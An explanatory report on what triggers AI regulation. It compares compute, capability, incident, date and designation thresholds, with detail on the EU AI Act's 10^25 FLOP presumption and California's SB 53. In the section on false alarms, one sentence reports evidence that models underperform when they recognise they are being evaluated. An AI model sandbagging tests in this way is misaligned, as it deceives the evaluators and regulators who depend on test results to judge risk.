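# What switches AI rules on: capability and compute thresholds, incidents and scheduled reviews compared

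## What a trigger is and how to judge one

In AI policy, a trigger is a condition that makes a duty apply once it is met. For example, a company may have no duties to a government while it builds small AI models, but have to give it test results, risk assessments and accident reports once one of its models passes a certain size. Governments began to write triggers for advanced AI in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 attached reporting duties to very large training runs. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, and the leading AI companies have put their own triggers into published safety policies. The choice of trigger determines when a duty begins, so the same safety test can be required before a model exists or only after the model has hurt someone.

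An invented rule shows the parts:

> A company that develops general-purpose AI models and trains one with more than 10^24 FLOP must send the regulator its safety test results within 30 days of finishing training.

This rule covers companies that develop general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots. The condition is a training run above 10^24 FLOP, a unit explained below. The duty is to send in test results, and the deadline is 30 days. Only the condition is the trigger, but changing the other three parts can strengthen or severely weaken the rule even if the threshold stays the same. For example, a lawmaker could weaken it by exempting small companies, accepting a one-page summary, or allowing a year. The AI Act and the Biden order both used training compute as a trigger, but the order mainly required companies to report, while the Act also requires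 them to assess and reduce risks.

### Counting training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in the output and slightly adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Most of them are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, so the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

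FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about a thousand such chips would need a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times 10^25.

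There are two ways to do the count, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set side by side. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the training time, and by the share of peak speed they actually reach (usually 20 to 60 percent for language models). The other starts from the model:

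C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and passing the correction back takes about four. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more. Meta trained the model on 16,384 chips with a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s each. At 40 percent of peak, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate both the compute and the training time before training starts, which is a large part of compute's appeal to lawmakers.

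There is less agreement on what to include in the count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because refining the model afterward usually took about 1 percent as much compute. That advice soon became outdated. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on such refinement.

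### Five kinds of trigger

Changing only the condition in the invented rule produces each of the five kinds of trigger found in AI policy.

| Kind of trigger | The duty applies to a company... | When anyone can know |
|---|---|---|
| Input | that trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or spends over $100 million on training | Before training, as an estimate |
| Measured capability | whose model, in tests, helps a novice make a biological weapon | After training and testing |
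| Event | whose model causes a serious accident | After the accident, once someone notices |
| Date | on 1 March each year | Always |
| Official decision | that the regulator has named | When the regulator decides |

Cost and compute triggers can be grouped together because most of the cost of a large training run is compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Capability triggers appear mostly in company policies, often as if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Event triggers have long been used in aviation, where an accident triggers a report to a safety board. A date can start a duty, force a review of a rule or, in a sunset clause, end the rule.

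The fifth kind, designation, is common in finance. American regulators can name a financial institution "systemically important", which subjects it to stricter supervision. This lets officials act on cases that no formula covers, but it also makes the duty depend on who holds office. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the American framework for these designations became tighter in 2023 and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change.

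### Lines, presumptions and proxies

Some thresholds decide whether rules cover a company at all, and others add duties for companies already covered. The European Union has one of each. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only forecasts the weather doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. Extra duties begin a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. A mistake at the lower threshold removes more oversight than a mistake at the upper one, because a company that wrongly falls below the lower threshold escapes all the rules for general-purpose models.

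A threshold can also be hard or soft. A hard threshold imposes the duty on every company that crosses it, with no chance to object. The European threshold of 10^25 is soft. The law presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk, but the developer may try to prove otherwise. Heim and Koessler think this suits compute because compute is only a rough guide to danger. The right to object may be of little use at first, however. Erben and colleagues note that a developer who notifies the authorities before training has no model to test yet and can only point to similar ones.

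Rules rely on triggers because nobody can measure a model's risk directly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested after the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. They concede that a threshold is always somewhat arbitrary, since it sets a sharp cutoff while most risks vary continuously. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^24, but under the invented rule only the first model's developer has to report.

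The quantity is usually a proxy for what lawmakers care about. Compute, for example, is three steps removed from risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these relationships is imprecise, and sensibly recommend attaching light, reversible duties to crude proxies and keeping burdensome ones for better measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes a little further and rejects any use of compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

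Bommasani and colleagues sort the available quantities into four groups, and have reservations about each.

- Properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, seem to them a poor choice. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and a headcount rule would also cover huge firms in other industries that are merely trying AI out.
- Costs, including training compute, are easy to estimate early, but policymakers should not rely on them alone.
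- Properties of the model, such as its score on a hacking test, come closer to the danger. The trouble is agreeing on which tests to trust.
- Impact, such as the number of users, also fits many policy goals. Developers often lack the figures, above all when anyone can download the model.

By default, they advise picking the quantity that matches the rule's purpose, then checking how early anyone can know its value, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. They also want lawmakers to keep the power to change the threshold or replace the metric altogether. Commenters on the group's draft disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having, but all who discussed them accepted that they have significant flaws.

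### Three tests

Erben and colleagues consider a technical indicator fit for preventive regulation only if regulators can measure it before a model's release, companies cannot easily game it, and it keeps working as the technology advances. These three conditions are also good tests for any other kind of trigger.

Lead time is the time between the moment a trigger is met and the moment the harm it guards against becomes possible. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can predict its compute with high confidence between a few days and two weeks before the main training run, which then takes two to six months. A law that applies to the planned run therefore gives a regulator months of warning, although for most of that time there is no model to examine. A capability trigger can't be applied until there is something to test. An incident trigger comes too late for the accident that sets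 it off and can only help against the next one. Mehta observes that AI companies often use their most capable models internally first, so harm may become possible well before a public launch.

A trigger resists gaming if a company can't easily avoid the duty while still building an equally dangerous model. Heim and Koessler rate compute highly on this criterion because, with a given training method, less compute means a less capable model, whereas a developer might lower its score on a benchmark and leave the model's real abilities almost intact. This argument holds only as long as the method stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold, including refining a smaller existing model and spending more compute each time the model answers a question. A company could also misreport its compute. *Hardware-Level Governance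 of AI Compute* (2026) examined three jurisdictions, including the European Union and the United States, and found that none had an independent technical means of checking developers' compute figures.

A trigger is durable if it keeps picking out the right models as algorithms improve. It can fail this test even if nobody cheats. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, or four doublings, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23.

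Meanwhile, rising training budgets push more models over any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025 and that, on current trends, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. So the same threshold can become too lax for small, efficient models and too strict for large, ordinary ones. One remedy is to define the threshold relative to other systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition updates automatically as the best systems improve, but the number of systems it covers depends on the pace of progress.

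### False alarms and misses

Any threshold set on a proxy will cover some harmless models (false alarms) and leave out some dangerous ones (misses). Suppose 20 models are ranked from most training compute to least, and the 1st, 3rd, 7th and 18th are dangerous. A regulator is choosing between a high threshold, which covers the top 4, and a low one, which covers the top 10.

| | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | False alarms | Misses |
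|---|---|---|---|---|
| High line | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low line | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Moving from the high line to the low one avoids one miss but adds five false alarms. The move is worthwhile only if a miss does more than five times the damage of a false alarm. Lowering the line further, to 18th place, avoids the last miss but adds seven more false alarms.

The damage from a false alarm depends on the duty it triggers. Few would object if seven developers had to file a two-page form unnecessarily, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that requiring a full outside audit might lead some small startups to give up on launching a product. This is why Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a first filter. In the example, the low threshold would oblige ten developers to test their models, and the results would decide which of them must adopt expensive safeguards. If the tests worked perfectly, three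 developers would have to adopt the safeguards and the other seven would have paid only for a test. The tests may not work perfectly, though, and Mehta cites evidence that models can underperform when they recognise that they are being evaluated.

Testing models above the line doesn't help with the model in 18th place, because nobody looks at it. Such models are plausible. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, and specialised scientific models like it can need far less compute than large language models. A regulator with the power to designate models could still designate one like this, provided someone had told the regulator about it.

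Incident triggers involve the same trade-off, but it depends on how an incident is defined rather than on a number. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it later, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones. A narrow list will miss harms that nobody foresaw. Some listed harms will also go unreported, since there is evidence from medicine that compliance can be low even when reporting bad reactions to vaccines is mandatory.

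## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP presumption

Providers of general-purpose AI models that cross 10^25 FLOP of training compute face the European Union's strictest duties for such models, and must first notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the legal test for systemic risk is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish before a model has been trained, so a model whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

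According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the bar for "most advanced" will rise as models improve. But the 10^25 figure dates from 2023 and stays the same until the Commission changes it. Most of the arguments about the threshold stem from this mismatch. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

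### Notifying, contesting and designating

Article 52 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before training starts. Even if the estimate falls short of 10^25, a provider should keep tracking compute, including after release, because the Commission treats later updates by the same provider as part of the same model. The notification can be short, but it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25, for instance) and explain how the provider calculated it.

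A provider that disagrees with the presumption can send its arguments along with the notification. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can support them with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet, and with details of the model's size, its training data and the tools it will use. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, don't help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. This seems right, given that safeguards can fail.

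The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the provider contests the presumption, and they end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the provider a draft of its decision and hear its response. A provider whose arguments succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

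Designation is for models that the threshold misses. The Commission can name a general-purpose model below 10^25 if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria, which Heim and Koessler list as follows:

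- the number of parameters
- the quality and quantity of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A modest model could therefore qualify mainly because a great many people use it. But Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission couldn't use this power on a specialised drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn, however dangerous it was.

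The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed 10^25 FLOP, and the provider may have to pay a fine. For a model below the threshold, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. That provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after each refusal. The Commission has had the power to make all these decisions since 2 August 2025.

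### What the provider must then do

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) also lists adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These providers must also meet the requirements for every general-purpose model, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model has systemic risk.

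A provider must keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in development or use, a period the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. The provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. If it uses its own methods instead, it can expect more questions from the Commission.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

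### What counts toward 10^25

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. The European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, not just the main training run. This includes compute used to refine the model later and to generate artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

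Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The approximation 6 × parameters × training tokens gives:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10 percent short of the threshold. The company then has the model write 5 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions, keeps the best tenth, and trains the model further on that tenth. Writing a token needs only the forward pass of a training step, about two operations per parameter.

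| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best 0.5 trillion | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.03 × 10^25 |

The model is now just over the threshold because the company has to count the text it discarded. If it had to count only the text it kept, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and no notification would be required.

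Real cases near the threshold will be less clear, because the Commission tolerates an error of up to 30 percent in estimates of training compute. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

Providers need not count compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments, or research that only informed their staff. In distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, they also need not count the parent's training. This second exclusion is harder to defend, since the parent's training clearly contributes to what the small model can do.

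The Commission was stricter on merged models than its outside advisers were. Erben and colleagues considered a model made by combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. They suggested counting only the compute of the largest component model, but admitted that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission wants providers to count the compute used for every component model.

Unlike the 10^25 FLOP presumption, the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models is only an indication, and it uses a narrower count that includes just the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP may be. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as typical of a model with a billion parameters, but the relationship is rough. Among eight small models in its own examples,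 the one with the most parameters (3.8 billion) used the least compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model does too, and the company must notify the Commission. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

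The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly three weeks on the chips Meta used to train it. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama, more than the threshold for systemic risk, and still fall below the one-third mark. The one-third rule, too, is only an indication. But a modification that takes little compute can also be dangerous, for example if it removes a model's safeguards, and a test based on compute is unlikely to identify it.

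### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give three main reasons for using compute thresholds. The first is that training compute can be estimated early, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still being built. Forecasts of a model's capabilities are too unreliable for this.

Outsiders can also check compute more easily than capabilities. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. Testing capabilities requires access to the model and considerable expertise. But this advantage is still largely theoretical in Europe. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act allows regulators to demand usage data from cloud companies, and no cloud company holds this data for developers that use their own chips.

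The third property is that compute tracks capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly go with better prediction of the next word. But they don't consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on individual tasks. A regulator worried about hacking can infer from a compute figure that a model is probably capable in general, but not whether it can hack.

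Heim and Koessler add that training compute rises with cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. In 2024 they estimated that renting chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. These estimates exclude salaries and experiments. The cost of a run falls as chips improve, so the threshold protects fewer small companies each year.

One objection to the threshold is that it can miss dangerous small models and capture harmless large ones. AI tools for biology typically need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and some could help with dangerous work. Epoch AI suspects that the video generators Sora and Veo 2 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, though neither seems likely to help anyone build a weapon. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that compute thresholds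 might soon be obsolete.

Heim and Koessler grant much of this but reply that compute is only meant as a first filter. A large model that turns out to be harmless should therefore be able to leave the regime, and under Article 52 it can. They point out that other fields use such filters too. American environmental regulators, for instance, do a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Small, dangerous models are partly a matter for other laws, such as rules on how people use AI, liability law and criminal law. Heim and Koessler considered a separate compute threshold for biology but were unsure it would work, because it would cover many developers and because data quality matters more there.

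The reply works better for large harmless models than for small dangerous ones. It also depends on the threshold placing little burden on developers who cross it. Under the Act, those developers must reduce risks as well as look for them, which Heim and Koessler admit may go further than they would like. They hoped the code of practice would make the expensive safeguards depend on test results.

### How many models have crossed it

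No official list of models above 10^25 FLOP appears in the main counts, which all rely on estimates by researchers.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 reported by its developer, several more estimated | Heim and Koessler |
| End of 2024 | 24 | Kumar and Manning |
| April 2025 | About 30 | Kumar and Manning |
| Mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more uncertain | Epoch AI |
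| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 | Kumar and Manning |

The jump in late 2024 is partly due to a difference in how models were counted. Epoch AI's list includes models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that were already out in July 2024 but that Heim and Koessler didn't name.

Many developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Outsiders checking compute without help from the developer or its cloud company can therefore tell a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 10^26, but not always one trained with 8 × 10^24 from one trained with 1.2 × 10^25.

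The forecast comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total AI compute, assuming about fourfold growth a year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their 90 percent interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models. They projected that each year would add more models than the one before.

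The Commission may have to supervise fewer models than forecast, because some will never be sold in Europe. It may also have to supervise more, because the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing models and relies on a database that omits less prominent models. Even the low end of the forecast interval is three times the April 2025 count.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, and the yearly number would hardly grow.

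### The dispute over raising it

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Governments were asking for this before the duties began. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government wanted an update by 2 August 2025.

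That date passed without a revision. A few days earlier, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The experts in favour of a revision included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn about AI risks, so the demand didn't come only from people who wanted less regulation. The Commission promised to brief member states in September, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

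In October 2025 the Commission's research service published the study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 or 20 most advanced models.

The simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, came out in November and did not change the threshold. The CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package missed an opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

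An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens more models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

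Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption from most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The list has compute figures for 25 of them, and only two exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The other 23 include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B and both models from France's Mistral, the only European developer on the list. Almost all of the 23 were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission raised the threshold before then, most of those providers would never face the full duties.

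This would do little harm for GPT-4 or the first Mistral Large, which are no longer among the most advanced models. The eight models without figures are more troubling, because outsiders can't tell which side of 10^26 they fall on, and they include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in mid-2025.

The case against raising the threshold is that more efficient training lets a new model do more with 10^25 FLOP than GPT-4 could. Erben and colleagues accept that this is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover every model with a given level of capability. They favour raising it because they think the aim should be to monitor the most advanced models, and because regulators can properly examine only a limited number of models. The Act's definition supports their view, since it refers to the most advanced models rather than to a fixed level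 of danger.

A higher threshold would also make designation more important, because the Commission would itself have to designate any dangerous model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Yet the February note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. Raising the threshold without that work would leave the Commission more reliant on designation but less equipped to use it.

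Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP might reduce the number of models covered only briefly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment. About 30 models were above 10^25 in April 2025, so the tenfold increase would set the count back by less than two years. Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that stays at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold would currently be 5 × 10^25, five times the present one and half the 10^26 they recommend.

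## The 10^26 FLOP line in United States law

California and New York already regulate developers whose models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, the higher threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended for Europe. Both states reserve their heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. When California passed its law in 2025, lawyers expected the threshold to cover more companies as training runs grew. At the end of 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that some of the year's most advanced models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

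### From an executive order to state laws

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both numbers were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own.

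President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, describes the repeal as part of a wider turn against AI regulation. By Epoch AI's count, the first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared the following month, so the order never applied to a released model of that size.

California's legislature had meanwhile put the same number into SB 1047, but the bill covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The cost test might well have mattered more than the compute test. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching $100 million, and that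 amount would have grown as chips became cheaper.

To keep its thresholds current, *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the 2027 deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency updated it, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

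In his veto message, Newsom objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest and most expensive models (reprinted in California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025, analysis of SB 53). He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no lower one for biology. The main change was that SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they do about risk, while SB 1047 would have required them to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, still thinks Newsom should have signed the first.

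New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws define covered models and developers identically, except that the New York act exempts universities' academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

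Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
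|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | On California's model |
| Company test for the upper tier | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Separate tier for large frontier developers |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Every frontier developer | Basic report at each release; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Same release report; incident reports within 72 hours | Transparency and incident reporting, on California's model |
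| Large frontier developers, in addition | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; channel for anonymous staff reports | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; registration with the state and a share of its costs | Safety framework; independent audit every year from 2028 |

The revenue test in California and New York includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the upper tier by training its models in a small subsidiary. But because the test counts only revenue, a start-up with billions from investors and no product yet could train the most powerful model in the world and still be in the lower tier. This matters in California because only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking the law's publishing and reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers also have to publish and report, but they can't be fined for failing to.

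### A company above the threshold, a model below it

SB 53 uses the threshold to define both a frontier model and a frontier developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer at the start of its first such training run. The definition sets no end date for this status, so the company keeps it even if all its later models are smaller.

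Most of the duties, however, apply only to the frontier models themselves. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), divides the duties as follows.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Which of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Not silencing or punishing safety staff who report catastrophic risks | Every frontier developer | Any foundation model |
| Running an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large frontier developers | Any foundation model |
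| Publishing a basic report at release | Every frontier developer | Only those above 10^26 |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Only those above 10^26 |
| Making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Only those above 10^26 |
| Publishing and following a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Only those above 10^26 |
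| Summarising risk assessments in the release report | Large frontier developers | Only those above 10^26 |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Only those above 10^26 |

The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and has a wide range of possible uses. The definition sets no minimum amount of compute.

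Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains model A with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later, using better methods, it trains model B from scratch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and B scores higher than A on every test. The company is still a large frontier developer because of A. But it can release B without a report, leave B out of its safety framework, and use B internally without sending the state a risk assessment. If B causes a serious accident, SB 53 encourages but does not require the company to report it. The law does protect an engineer on the safety team who warns the Attorney General that B could cause a catastrophe, because its whistleblower rules apply to all the company's foundation models.

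The result would be different if B were a modified version of A. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so B would start with A's 2 × 10^26 FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning and often behave alike, and suggests that policymakers might regulate developers or whole families of models instead of individual models. SB 53 does this for modified versions of a frontier model, but a separately trained model has to cross the threshold by itself.

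The law also doesn't cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a modest amount of compute, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's guidelines have their one-third rule for the same purpose, but California now has no equivalent.

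### How SB 53 lost its adjustable threshold

In July 2025, Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The draft had a compute threshold and let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening small start-ups.

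The bill changed again on 5 September, less than a month before it became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns" and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless amended, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after tech industry lobbying.

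Three of the September amendments concerned the bill's scope:

- The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million, although developers below it kept some lighter duties.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill. This created the gap that model B falls into, and the whistleblower rules, which still refer to foundation models, look like a remnant of the broader draft.
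- The Attorney General lost the power to change who was covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027.

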